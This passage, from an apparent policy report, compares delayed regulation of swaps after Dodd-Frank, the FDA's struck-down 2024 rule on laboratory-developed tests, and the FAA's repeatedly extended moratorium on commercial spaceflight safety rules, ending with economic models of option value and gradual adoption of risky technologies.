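| 16 July 2011 | General effective date; the CFTC postponed many duties | 10.6 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 12 October 2012 | First date for reporting credit and interest-rate swaps to repositories | 11.8 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 31 December 2012 | Dealers began to register with the CFTC; public price reports began | 12.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
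| 11 March 2013 | Clearing began for dealers and active private funds | 12.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 9 September 2013 | Clearing reached the last group, including pension plans | 12.7 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| February 2014 | Platform trading became compulsory for the most common cleared swaps | 13.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| September 2016 | The largest dealers began to post initial margin on uncleared swaps | 15.7 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
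| November 2021 | Dealers in security-based swaps registered with the SEC | 20.9 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| September 2022 | The last group of firms began to post initial margin | 21.7 | 14.0 | 12.1 |

The CFTC acknowledged that a dealer's actual start depended on the definition of "swap dealer", which makes the October 2012 date less firm. Registration began at the end of 2012 with 65 firms, including most of the major US banks, according to WatersTechnology's *Swap Dealer Registration, Real-Time Data Reporting Begins*.

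Congress excluded swaps from federal futures law for 9.6 years, and bringing them fully back took another 12.1 years after it reversed that decision. The second figure somewhat overstates the delay, because reporting and clearing, the duties that would have helped most in September 2008, applied to the biggest firms within three years of the new statute. But the collateral rule, which is the most relevant to AIG's case, did not apply even to the largest dealers until eight years after AIG's rescue.

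The clearing requirement also applied only to new swaps. A company that signed a ten-year swap the day before the rule began could leave it uncleared until it expired in 2023, as long as someone reported it.

### Why it took so long

Much of the early delay came from defining terms. Title VII places duties on "swap dealers" and "major swap participants" who trade "swaps", and required the CFTC and the SEC to define these terms further. Until they did, a firm could not be sure whether a duty applied to it. The agencies finished defining "swap dealer" in May 2012, 22 months after the statute became law. The CFTC dated the "new era" of swaps regulation from 12 October of that year, when the basic definitions were complete.

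The missed deadline also meant that some swaps might again have counted as illegal off-exchange futures once the exclusions of 2000 lapsed, as dealers had feared in the 1980s. To prevent this, the CFTC granted temporary relief modelled on its 1993 exemption, which Congress had found too weak and replaced with the exclusions in 2000. The relief was to expire by the end of 2011, but the CFTC extended it to July 2012, as DerivSource reported, and then extended it again (CFTC 2012). It helped to keep the market operating while regulators replaced the exclusions.

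Congress also divided the market between two agencies. The SEC got most swaps tied to securities, such as a credit default swap on one company's bonds, and the CFTC got the rest, including credit default swaps on broad indexes. Anyone who traded both had to follow two sets of rules on two timetables. In June 2011 the SEC gave temporary relief from "substantially all" of the requirements about to apply to its swaps, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. The CFTC registered its first dealers eighteen months later, while the SEC took more than ten years to register its own.

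Neither agency had much money. In 2007 the CFTC had about 450 staff and a budget of $98 million, each roughly an eighth of the SEC's, although futures and options trading had grown fivefold in the previous decade. Greenberger told the Senate in 2011 that the CFTC had 650 staff by 2010 and that its chairman, Gary Gensler, wanted about 400 more for the new work. An $11 million cut to the agency's technology budget had stopped work on a program to scan trades for suspicious patterns. The Senate investigators had pointed out that the CFTC, unlike other federal financial regulators, could not charge fees to the markets it oversaw. It therefore depended on yearly appropriations from Congress, where opponents of the new rules could also press for a smaller budget.

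Some of the delay was deliberate and probably sensible. The CFTC phased in its first clearing requirement over six months, starting with dealers and active funds and ending with pension plans (CFTC, 2012). Before requiring any class of swaps to be cleared, it also had to invite public comment and consider what would happen if the clearing house failed. A rushed mandate could have pushed trillions of dollars of contracts into clearing houses that were not ready for them.

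Two trade associations also sued to block the CFTC's rule limiting the size of positions in energy and other commodities, including swaps. Title VII had directed the CFTC to set such limits, which NYMEX had been unable to impose on Amaranth's trading on ICE. In September 2012, a federal judge threw out the rule two weeks before it was due to take effect. The CFTC adopted a replacement in 2020.

### The exemptions that users won

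Airlines, manufacturers and other companies that use swaps to hedge argued that clearing would burden them by requiring them to set aside cash for margin. One of the main arguments in Congress was over how much of the market to exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service, 38% of the world market in 2009 was between dealers, 44% was between a dealer and another financial institution, and only 18% involved a non-financial company. A clearing rule limited to trades between dealers would have missed nearly two-thirds of the market.

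Congress settled on exempting non-financial companies from clearing, but only for swaps that hedge their commercial risks. An airline can skip clearing for a swap that fixes its fuel price, but not for a speculative one. The agencies could also exempt banks with $10 billion or less in assets. A company that uses the exemption must tell the regulator how it generally meets its obligations on uncleared swaps, and the swap must still be reported to a repository. This is a much better exemption than the one in the 2000 Act, because officials can see how much trading uses it. If risky business moved into non-financial firms, as some in Congress feared, officials should be able to see it in the reports.

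Foreign affiliates were harder to regulate, because a US bank could have its London subsidiary sign a swap instead of signing it in New York. In 2013 the CFTC issued guidance that applied many of its rules to foreign subsidiaries whose debts a US parent had guaranteed. Some large banks responded by removing the guarantees, so that trades between those subsidiaries and foreign customers fell outside several of the US rules. European regulators had similar requirements or were writing them, so the trades didn't necessarily escape oversight altogether. But if such a subsidiary got into trouble, its US parent might well rescue it even without a guarantee to protect its own reputation, as banks had done with their off-balance-sheet vehicles in 2007.

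### What improved and what stayed out

The clearest change is that many more swaps go through clearing houses. Almost no credit default swaps did in 2008. By the early 2020s, clearing houses were a party to more than half of credit default swaps and roughly three-quarters of interest-rate derivatives worldwide, by notional amount. These shares somewhat overstate how much is cleared, because a clearing house turns one contract between two traders into two. Greenberger had suggested that the reform would be working if 90% of standardised swaps were cleared and traded on exchanges. The worldwide figures are not a direct measure of this, since they also include customised swaps and trades outside US law.

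Clearing concentrates risk, a drawback the President's Working Group had noted in 1999. If a large clearing house failed, most of the market would fail with it. Supervisors at least know where that risk is and can monitor it, which was not true of the risk at AIG.

The gain in information is harder to measure. Regulators now have records of individual swaps, which they lacked before 2008, but the records are useful only if the agencies can analyze them. In 2007, before this data existed, the Senate investigators found that the CFTC already had limited ability to process daily transactions or to combine data from different exchanges. Reporting swaps to several repositories under two regulators added to that work.

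Officials deliberately left some of the market outside the main duties. In 2012 the Treasury Secretary used a power in the Act to exempt most foreign-exchange swaps and forwards from clearing and platform trading, though not from reporting. The $8 billion threshold for registering as a dealer was supposed to be provisional, and the agencies had said it might fall to $3 billion, but in 2018 the CFTC kept it at $8 billion. Swaps by firms below the threshold still have to be reported.

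## Laboratory tests: how a policy of not enforcing became hard to reverse

Congress brought swaps back under oversight by passing new laws. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate laboratory tests under an existing 1976 law, which it said had always covered them. For 48 years it had mostly chosen not to apply that law to the tests. In 2024 it decided to start applying it, but a federal court then ruled that the FDA had never had the power to regulate them.

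A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. A hospital laboratory might develop its own test for the level of an anti-rejection drug in a transplant patient's blood. If a manufacturer sells a kit for the same purpose, the FDA regulates the kit as a medical device, even if it uses the same chemicals and machines as the hospital's test.

### From hospital benches to national laboratories

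The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 created a comprehensive system for regulating devices. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the agency made a practice of not enforcing it against most laboratories. These laboratories did not have to tell the FDA which tests they offered, report errors that harmed patients, or get approval before using a test.

The policy of not enforcing made sense at first. Laboratories made these tests in small volumes for local patients, often to diagnose rare diseases. Skilled staff did the work by hand, usually in the same institution as the doctor who read the result.

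By 2024 many of the tests relied on complex instruments and software. Large companies marketed them nationwide and ran them in very large volumes on samples from across the country. Doctors used them to diagnose cancer and heart disease, predict a person's risk of other illnesses and choose treatments. The FDA's working definition did not prevent this growth, because it required a test to be designed and run within a single laboratory but did not limit where the samples came from. The FDA also suspected some firms of using the label for tests that did not meet even that definition.

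Laboratories, unlike kit makers, did not have to satisfy the FDA, so firms had a reason to offer a test as a laboratory service, much as Goodhart's argument would predict. But laboratories also developed tests because nobody sold a suitable kit, which is often the case in cancer care and rare diseases, according to ADLM's *Lab Advocate*. Their early tests for BRCA mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, became part of standard care.

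The FDA estimated that 1,181 laboratories were offering 79,114 of these tests and would add about 10,000 a year, according to Papagiannopoulos's legal review, *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. These figures are less exact than they look, because the FDA admitted that there was no reliable inventory of the tests on the market.

### The other federal law

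Laboratories were regulated even without FDA enforcement. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees every laboratory that tests human samples. A laboratory running complex tests needs a director who is a physician or has a relevant doctorate. It must also pass regular inspections and show several times a year that its staff can get correct results. Laboratories argued that this oversight was enough, and that FDA review would add cost and delay useful tests.

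The FDA replied that CLIA inspectors check how well a laboratory performs its tests, while FDA reviewers check the tests' design. Its best example involves biotin, a vitamin supplement. By combining reports from several manufacturers, the FDA discovered that high doses were causing wrong results in certain blood tests. Manufacturers redesigned the affected tests that were listed in the FDA's database. But laboratory-made tests weren't listed there, so the FDA could not tell which of them had the same fault, and some laboratories may still be using faulty ones.

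### How strong the evidence of harm was

In November 2015 the FDA published twenty case studies of laboratory tests that had harmed or might have harmed patients. Sachs (2015) noted in *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory Developed Tests* that the report came out just before a House hearing, and that members had asked for evidence of harm at the previous hearing. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), whose members develop and run genetic tests, objected within a month. AMP's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015) argued that a report used to justify regulation should rest on complete and sound science.

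Some of the harm was serious. The FDA later cited ovarian cancer screening tests offered to women without symptoms. Some women had major surgery they did not need before researchers showed that the tests did not work. Still, twenty cases among tens of thousands of tests do not establish how often such harm occurs. The FDA had little means of finding out, because it had not been requiring laboratories to report harm.

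Better evidence came from New York, which reviews laboratory tests itself. The state told the FDA that more than half of laboratories' original applications could not be approved because of design flaws, inadequate data or unreliable processes. That figure includes ordinary applicants as well as notorious failures, though some laboratories presumably fixed the problems and won approval later. In one direct comparison with an FDA-authorised test, only 7 of 19 laboratories correctly reported every genetic variant, a number that a reanalysis raised to 8.

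AMP (2026) cites other studies in which laboratories did very well, including a comparison with FDA-approved tests for three cancer genes. Results may vary a lot between laboratories and types of test. Even a perfectly accurate measurement of a protein can mislead patients if the protein has little to do with the disease.

The FDA estimated the benefits of regulating the tests at about $3.5 billion a year and the costs at $1.3 billion. Its range for the benefits was $1 billion to $11 billion, so the central figure deserves only moderate trust. The laboratories' worry about access was reasonable. The FDA expected each application for review to cost between $250,000 and $4.5 million, which a laboratory might never recover from a test for a rare disease. A special route for devices that serve few patients had existed for over thirty years, but only six diagnostic products had used it. Even so,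 the laboratory managers Pew interviewed generally agreed that well-designed FDA oversight could improve patient safety.

### Attempts at re-entry before 2024

The FDA circulated a draft policy in 1992 that asserted authority over the tests. Laboratories objected, and the agency dropped the draft and assured them it did not intend to use this authority routinely. In 2010 it said it was reconsidering that position, and in 2014 it issued draft guidance that would have phased in regulation over nine years.

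The House Appropriations Committee told the FDA in 2016 to stop work on the guidance and help Congress write a law instead. The agency agreed in January 2017 to leave time for legislation. Three years later, lawyers at its parent department wrote a memo questioning whether the FDA had the authority at all.

The main bill was the VALID Act, which would have put kits and laboratory tests into one new category under the FDA. In 2022 a Senate committee added it to a bill on the fees that companies pay the FDA. The House passed its own fee bill without it, by 392 votes to 28, according to CAP's *Senate HELP Committee Advances VALID Act to Senate Floor*. VALID never became law. In 2008 Congress had passed new powers over energy trading in a similar way, by attaching them to a farm bill. Cortez found that it usually takes a tragedy or massive failure to reopen a question like this, but the 2015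 scandal over the blood-testing company Theranos was not enough to get VALID through Congress.

### The rule of May 2024

The FDA then acted alone. It proposed a rule in October 2023, received more than 6,500 comments and published the final version on 6 May 2024. The change to the regulations was ten words long. It stated that diagnostic products are devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". In the same document, the FDA set out a timetable for ending its policy of not enforcing:

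| Start | What the FDA would expect of laboratories | Tests already in use |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Report harm and corrections; keep complaint files | Included |
| May 2026 | Register, list tests, meet labelling rules and follow rules for research use | Included |
| May 2027 | Follow rules on quality, including design | Record-keeping only |
| November 2027 | Submit high-risk tests for review | Exempt |
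| May 2028 | Submit other tests that need review | Exempt |

The last column shows a large concession to people who relied on existing tests. The FDA had proposed to apply all the requirements to these tests, but commenters persuaded it that many laboratories would drop good tests and some small laboratories might close. A patient who needs regular monitoring may have to use the same test at the same laboratory for years, because results from different tests aren't always comparable. The FDA therefore exempted existing tests from the most expensive requirements unless a laboratory changed them significantly, for example by adding machine learning. It made other exceptions, including one for tests that New York had approved.

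The FDA estimated that the duties in the first two stages would cost an average laboratory about $75,000, while quality rules and review would cost about $1.26 million. The agency could have required the cheaper duties decades earlier. Registration and harm reports would have given it an inventory of tests and much better evidence, and it would have been regularly using the authority it claimed. Laboratories might have sued then too, but the dispute would have reached a court when far less depended on the outcome.

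### What the court held about the text

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued 23 days after the FDA published the rule. AMP sued in August. On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the rule down nationwide.

He based the decision on the legal definition of a device, which includes an instrument, an apparatus, a machine and an "in vitro reagent", or a "similar or related article". These are all physical objects, whereas he held that a laboratory test is a professional service. A radiologist uses an X-ray machine, which is a device, but reading the X-ray is not.

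The FDA had argued that the chemicals and instruments in a test work together as a system, and that this system is a device no matter who assembles it. The argument is fair for a test that is almost identical to a kit. The judge answered that a kit is a packaged product for sale, whereas a laboratory brings its tools together temporarily to perform a service. That distinction fits a hospital pathologist better than an automated laboratory handling samples from the whole country. Papagiannopoulos points out that the judge also defined the tests as the work of a single laboratory and did not explain what would happen if more than one organisation developed a test.

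The judge reasoned that Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA in 1988 if the FDA already had authority over laboratory tests. The government replied that the two laws complement each other, because CLIA covers how laboratories perform tests and device law covers how the tests are designed.

### How the unused authority weakened the FDA's case

On the judge's reading of the text, the FDA would have lost in 1977 as well, and its long restraint only delayed the finding that it lacked the power. He did not hold that an agency loses a power by leaving it unused. He also acknowledged the relevance of the major questions doctrine but declined to rule on it. That doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance.

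But he did use the history to support his reading. He found that the FDA had claimed no authority to regulate laboratory tests as devices from 1976 until 1992, while the FDA said it had claimed that authority continuously since 1977. A record of enforcement would have settled the disagreement.

The 1988 law might also have looked different if the FDA had been enforcing. When Congress wrote CLIA, a House report described the existing federal regulation of laboratories without mentioning device law. This was accurate in practice, because the FDA was leaving laboratories alone. If the FDA had been reviewing their tests, Congress would have had a strong reason to say whether it should continue. Instead, the omission came to be treated as evidence that the FDA had no role.

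Device law carries criminal penalties. If laboratory tests had always been devices, tens of thousands of professionals had been breaking that law for nearly fifty years, protected only by a policy that the FDA said it could revoke at any time. The judge found this implausible. Each year of leniency had added to the number of supposed offenders and so made the FDA's legal theory harder to believe.

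Laboratories had invested on the assumption that the FDA would leave them alone. This reliance was not the judge's reason for striking down the rule, but it still affected the outcome, because the industry that had grown up under the policy had much more to lose than the small local laboratories of 1976 and had national associations to lobby and sue on its behalf. Reliance had already led the FDA to spare existing tests, but that concession did not prevent the lawsuits.

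The FDA's years of waiting for Congress also allowed the laboratories to argue in court that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass the kind of expansion the agency now wanted. And the delay meant that the court reviewed the rule under less favourable law. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended the practice under which courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judge Jordan considered this law plain, so the old practice might not have changed his mind, but another judge in the 1990s might have found it ambiguous.

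The ruling came ten weeks after a change of president, and the new administration did not appeal, so one trial judge's reading has decided the matter for now. On 19 September 2025 the FDA removed the ten words. Its accompanying notice, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), estimated that losing the rule would give up $3.7 billion a year in benefits and save $1.4 billion in costs. These were mostly the agency's 2024 figures reversed and adjusted for inflation. The agency cautioned that the ranges overlapped and left out any effect on innovation.

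Laboratory tests are now in much the same position as swaps after 2000, and the FDA would probably need a new statute to regulate them as devices.

### Laboratory oversight in 2026

Current proposals would mostly strengthen CLIA instead of restoring the FDA's role. On 19 May 2026, Representative Neal Dunn introduced the Enhancing CLIA Act, the first bill on diagnostics regulation since the judgment, according to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026). The bill would confirm that CMS, not the FDA, oversees laboratory-developed tests. It would also require CMS to create a public database of how the tests perform and how laboratories validated them, according to ASCP's *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026). The database would supply some of the information the FDA lacked when it investigated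 biotin.

CMS has meanwhile asked the public how to update its CLIA regulations. In its September reply, AMP maintained that CLIA is the only federal law governing these tests. But it also urged CMS to explicitly require laboratories to establish clinical validity, meaning that a result relates to the patient's condition. AMP says its members already do this. The request is still a notable concession from a winning plaintiff, because the FDA had argued that CLIA left roughly this gap.

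The American Society for Clinical Pathology, however, expects CMS to propose looser laboratory rules after the consultation, according to Sundling (2026) in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*. Sundling, a pathologist, warns that looser rules could lead to more misdiagnoses and dangerous delays in treatment.

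## Human spaceflight: how a waiting period came to be extended

The FDA lost in court over whether it had ever had authority over laboratory tests, but Congress settled that question for private spacecraft at the start. The *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004* gave the Department of Transportation authority over the safety of people on board, which it exercises through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The same law barred most rules under that authority for eight years. Congress later named this moratorium the "learning period" and has moved its end date eight times. If the current end date holds, the moratorium will have lasted twenty-three years.

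### What the FAA could still do

Scaled Composites, a US aerospace company, launched the first private crewed spaceflight in June 2004, six months before the Act. Congress wrote that space travel is "inherently risky" and that safety rules should evolve as the industry matures, so that they neither stifle technology nor expose people to avoidable risks.

Until the eight years were up, the FAA could act on passenger and crew safety only after something had gone wrong. It could restrict a design feature or operating practice that had killed or seriously injured someone on a commercial flight, or that had contributed to a close call, but it had to publish a description of the incident with the rule. After a serious injury, it could suspend a company's licence if further flights were likely to hurt more people.

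The moratorium never applied to the safety of people on the ground. According to the GAO, a company must show that it can fly without endangering uninvolved people or property to get a licence. Some of the resulting rules also protect the people on board. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) covered crew training and qualifications because the FAA considers the crew part of the system that keeps the public safe (a pilot who passes out, for example, can't steer away from a town).

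The rules for passengers relied on informed consent instead of safety standards. The company must tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. They sign to accept this and also sign a waiver of claims. Jeff Greason, who ran a small rocket company, welcomed an earlier version of the bill as a "fly at your own risk" regime, in a statement carried in SpaceRef's *House Approves H.R. 3752, The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004*.

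### SpaceShipTwo

The accident exception got its only real test ten years later, with SpaceShipTwo, a winged rocket that Scaled Composites was developing for the space tourism company Virgin Galactic. A carrier aircraft took it up and released it. For the descent, the crew could swing its tail upward by 60 degrees, a position called the feather, to steady and slow the craft. Locks held the tail in place until then. The crew was supposed to open the locks during the climb, at 1.4 times the speed of sound, so that a jammed lock would not force them to descend without the feather.

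On 31 October 2014 the copilot, Michael Alsbury, opened the locks at 0.82 times the speed of sound, according to SpaceNews. Near the speed of sound, the forces on the tail were too strong for the actuators holding it down. The feather deployed by itself and the craft broke apart about 13 seconds after its release. Alsbury died and the pilot was seriously injured. Debris fell across a five-mile area but hit nobody.

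The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, put the main blame on the company. Its report, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*, gives the probable cause as Scaled's failure to protect against a single human error that could destroy the vehicle. Alsbury had been working under time pressure, with vibration and loads he had not felt recently. The Space Review noted that it was also the first test flight on which the crew had to unlock the feather under rocket power.

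The NTSB also criticised the FAA. The FAA had limited contact with the company while it evaluated the test permit, and it missed opportunities when it reviewed the company's hazard analyses and waived some requirements. Smithsonian Magazine's *Co-Pilot's Error Caused Virgin Galactic Crash, Says NTSB* reports that the FAA had also failed to make sure Scaled fixed systems the agency had found hazardous. The moratorium is a poor excuse for these lapses, because the FAA was already reviewing the flight under the powers it had kept.

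### Why the accident did not lead to a safety rule

A week after the crash, the Los Angeles Times' *Virgin Galactic crash may trigger more spaceflight regulation* (2014) reported that it might lead to the first federal rules for the industry. The FAA issued none. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* notes that the law permits a rule after an accident but does not require one, and that the NTSB had not recommended new regulations. According to a report for the FAA by RAND, a policy research organisation, the NTSB's eight recommendations to the agency had other results, including a new committee on industry standards, revised waiver and inspection procedures, and a task group on which safety events companies should report.

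The wording of the exception probably mattered as well, because it lets the FAA restrict only the particular feature or practice that caused harm. The obvious rule after the SpaceShipTwo crash would have been against unlocking the feather too early, which is irrelevant to a company that flies capsules. The broader lesson was that no single human error should be able to destroy a spacecraft. The FAA could perhaps have called the lack of such protection a "design feature", but that reading would have been open to challenge. Any rule could apply only to flights carrying people for payment, so it would not have covered another test flight like Alsbury's.

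In November 2015, about thirteen months after the SpaceShipTwo crash, Congress reacted by extending the moratorium by seven and a half years, the longest extension so far. The crash harmed no customers or bystanders, unlike Amaranth's collapse, which may have raised household heating bills.

### Eight changes of date

The original eight years would have ended on 23 December 2012. The notes to U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* record every change since then:

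| Law passed | Kind of law | New end date | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2012 | Aviation reauthorisation | 1 October 2015 | 2 years 9 months |
| 30 September 2015 | Short-term aviation extension | 1 April 2016 | 6 months |
| 25 November 2015 | Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act | 1 October 2023 | 7 years 6 months |
| 30 September 2023 | Stopgap spending law | 1 January 2024 | 3 months |
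| 26 December 2023 | Short-term aviation extension | 9 March 2024 | 10 weeks |
| 8 March 2024 | Short-term aviation extension | 11 May 2024 | 9 weeks |
| 16 May 2024 | Aviation reauthorisation | 1 January 2025 | Nearly 8 months |
| 23 December 2024 | Annual defence authorisation | 1 January 2028 | 3 years |

Seven of these laws changed the date in the moratorium clause and gave no reason there. The exception is the November 2015 law, the only one in the list mainly about space. People who helped draft it told RAND they wanted to give companies time to learn how different designs and operations affected safety. They feared early rules would limit creativity and growth.

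A sunset clause is supposed to make a measure's supporters win a new vote to keep it. The votes that extended the moratorium were usually on much larger bills. A member of Congress who wanted it to end in December 2024 would have had to oppose a defence bill or have one line removed from it.

According to the dates in the table, the moratorium lapsed for five days in May 2024, after one law's end date and before the next law passed. The FAA proposed no rule during the lapse, and five days was hardly enough time to write one.

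Congress had not changed the date again by 17 November 2026, when Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* was last updated.

### RAND's study of readiness

In the November 2015 law, Congress also ordered a series of studies with deadlines. The FAA was to report on the industry's voluntary safety standards and suggest ways to measure readiness for regulation, and an independent organisation was to assess whether the industry and the government were ready. This was a far more definite plan than anyone made for swaps.

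RAND carried out the independent assessment, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023). It recommended letting the moratorium expire in October 2023, continuing to develop voluntary standards, setting up committees through which industry could advise on rules, and giving the FAA more resources. It did not recommend any specific rule or say when the FAA should issue one. The FAA paid for the study and stood to gain authority from it, though Congress had required it.

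The RAND team had no usable test of the industry's readiness, so it did not conclude that the industry had passed one. The FAA's measures were too vague to score and had no targets, and companies treated their safety data as proprietary. The people RAND interviewed struggled to name a clear threshold for ending the moratorium. One of the FAA's indicators of government readiness was the status of the moratorium itself, so each extension in effect counted as a sign that the government was not ready.

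Standards bodies had published twenty standards related to commercial spaceflight, but companies had not adopted them in a way that outsiders could verify, according to passages quoted in Behind the Black's *Report recommends Congress allow full regulation of commercial human spaceflight*. RAND did not find that the moratorium had helped standards develop. The FAA went further in September 2023, suggesting to Congress that the absence of rules might partly explain why there were so few standards. It said that it and the industry were ready to move to a new safety framework. The FAA has a legal duty to promote commercial spaceflight as well as regulate it, so this view is harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry.

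The companies disagreed. Through the FAA's industry advisory committee, all the US operators called the learning period "crucial". The committee said the industry would not be ready for regulation until flights were routine, "which could take decades". A senior SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze designs and slow technology that would make flights safer. In April 2025 a second industry committee, which the FAA had set up to advise on future rules, saw no urgent need for a new framework. It thought the slow development of standards matched the industry's small growth.

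By then Congress had already sided with the companies. It had received the studies it ordered, and the independent one recommended letting the waiting period end. Congress nevertheless extended it in December 2024, without requesting new or updated reports.

### How much there was to learn from

SpaceX's warning about freezing designs would have been hard to answer in 2012, because there were almost no flights to study. After the SpaceShipOne flights of 2004, no private company carried people to space until 2018. The FAA licensed or permitted only 15 commercial human spaceflights from 2004 through 2020, including test flights. It then oversaw 27 between January 2021 and June 2024, and the total reached 51 by May 2025.

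There have been too few flights to learn much about their safety. One of 36 suborbital flights, the SpaceShipTwo test, ended in a fatal accident. None of the roughly 15 orbital flights did, but even if the true risk were 18% per flight, there would be about a 5% chance of flying 15 times without a fatal accident. For comparison, NASA allows an estimated risk of losing the crew of at most 1 in 270 for spacecraft that companies build to carry its astronauts. To show that from flight experience alone, with 95% confidence, a company would need about 800 flights without losing a crew. At the pace of 2021 to 2024, the whole US industry would take about a century to fly that many.

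NASA did not wait for those flights; it judges a proposed design by its calculated chance of failure. NASA's job is easier than the FAA's because it can set terms in a contract for a particular spacecraft, while an FAA rule might have to cover winged rockets, capsules and balloons. Still, NASA's approach shows that an authority can set a safety requirement before flights become routine.

The wait has so far done little visible harm. No tourist or government astronaut had died on a commercial flight by November 2026. Passengers have been few, and they chose to go. When a spacecraft breaks up, the failure is public at once and does not bring down other companies, which is what officials feared AIG's collapse would do. Early rules might have prevented Alsbury's death, but they might also have locked in a worse design.

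The risk passengers accept is still very high. Koller and Nield (2021) put the fatal accident rate of human spaceflight, including government flights such as the Space Shuttle, at about 1%, more than 10,000 times that of commercial airlines. Informed consent is also weaker than it sounds. David's *Report Flags Safety of Commercial Space Travel* quotes two contributors to the RAND study, who wrote that people who choose to go to space may not have enough information to judge how safe it is. A dozen flights are too few to show how safe a vehicle is, and the internal data that would help passengers judge is proprietary.

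The lack of this information is the strongest objection to how Congress designed the learning period. RAND suggested that the FAA and industry find a way to collect and analyse safety data without publishing companies' secrets. The law already protects safety data that airlines volunteer to the government, but space companies have no equivalent protection. Congress could have created it in any of its eight extensions without regulating vehicle designs, and the whole industry would then have learned from each flight.

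Congress may well extend the moratorium again. The Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* asks for at least eight more years and for informed consent to continue indefinitely. If Congress lets the moratorium end in January 2028, the FAA will still have to propose rules, take comments and probably weigh costs against benefits. In 2023 it expected the process to take about five years, including its advisory committee's work, which is now finished. Final rules before 2030 would therefore be quick. The Congressional Research Service warns that a prominent accident could come first and push Congress and the FAA to write rules in a hurry.

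## When waiting pays, and cases where it worked

No tourist has died on a commercial spaceflight during the moratorium on passenger safety rules, so someone who favours waiting could reasonably ask what early rules would have added.

Early rules often fit badly because officials write them around the first version of a product. They can also protect established firms, since a national laboratory company can spread the cost of an FDA review over far more patients than a hospital can. Even the prospect of a rule may discourage firms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. Patents are only a rough measure of useful inventions, but a fall that large probably deprived patients of some benefit.

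The best argument for waiting is that mistakes are easier to discover when a product is in use. A rule that keeps a harmless product off the market tends to survive, because nobody sees the use that would have shown the fear was wrong. An authority that allows a harmful product has some chance of discovering the harm, though that depends on whether anyone is looking for it.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what waiting is worth when a decision can't be undone. Suppose that clearing a forest for farming is worth 110 if it happens now and 100 if it happens next year. Keeping the forest is worth either 200 or nothing, with equal chances, depending on whether its plants have medical uses. An official who must decide today compares 110 with an average of 100 and clears the forest. But if a year's research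 would settle the question, the official can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 200 and otherwise clear it for 100. Waiting is then worth 150 on average, 40 more than clearing today.

That extra 40 is the option value of waiting, which environmental economists often call quasi-option value because they had already used "option value" for something else. If clearing the forest now were worth 160, the official should still clear it now, and Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible project may be worth starting at once. The option value also disappears if the research never happens. OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

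The official in this example delays clearing the forest, whereas an exclusion usually delays the rules while the technology spreads. Option value supports this delay only if a bad rule would be harder to undo than a bad technology, and according to Collingridge, technologies can become very hard to undo. The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where society cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but cannot reverse the warming if it spends nothing.

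Whether waiting pays also depends on how people learn. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) separated information that people can get without going ahead from information that comes only from going ahead. Botanists can study a forest's plants without clearing it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off California. The argument for taking at least some of the risk is stronger in the second case. Fisher and Hanemann thought the first case was often more relevant to environmental decisions. Economists now disagree about which case describes AI.

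### How fast to adopt a technology that might be dangerous

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and sectors that have switched may then be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming.

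In one illustrative calculation, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it is expected to arrive in 20 years. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage in each would be one to five times what the sector produces. Under these assumptions, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6% and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8%.

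In the model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly only where the potential damage is large. Damage rises with capability, so such a technology would do more harm if it went wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay matters less. In sectors where the potential damage is small, faster growth means faster adoption.

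The 60-year figure is sensitive to the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4% a year. They show that adoption falls to zero as the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, and their faster case, at 3.8%, is very close to that limit. With a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, which reverses their order. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, but the argument for gradual adoption is more robust than any particular number of years.

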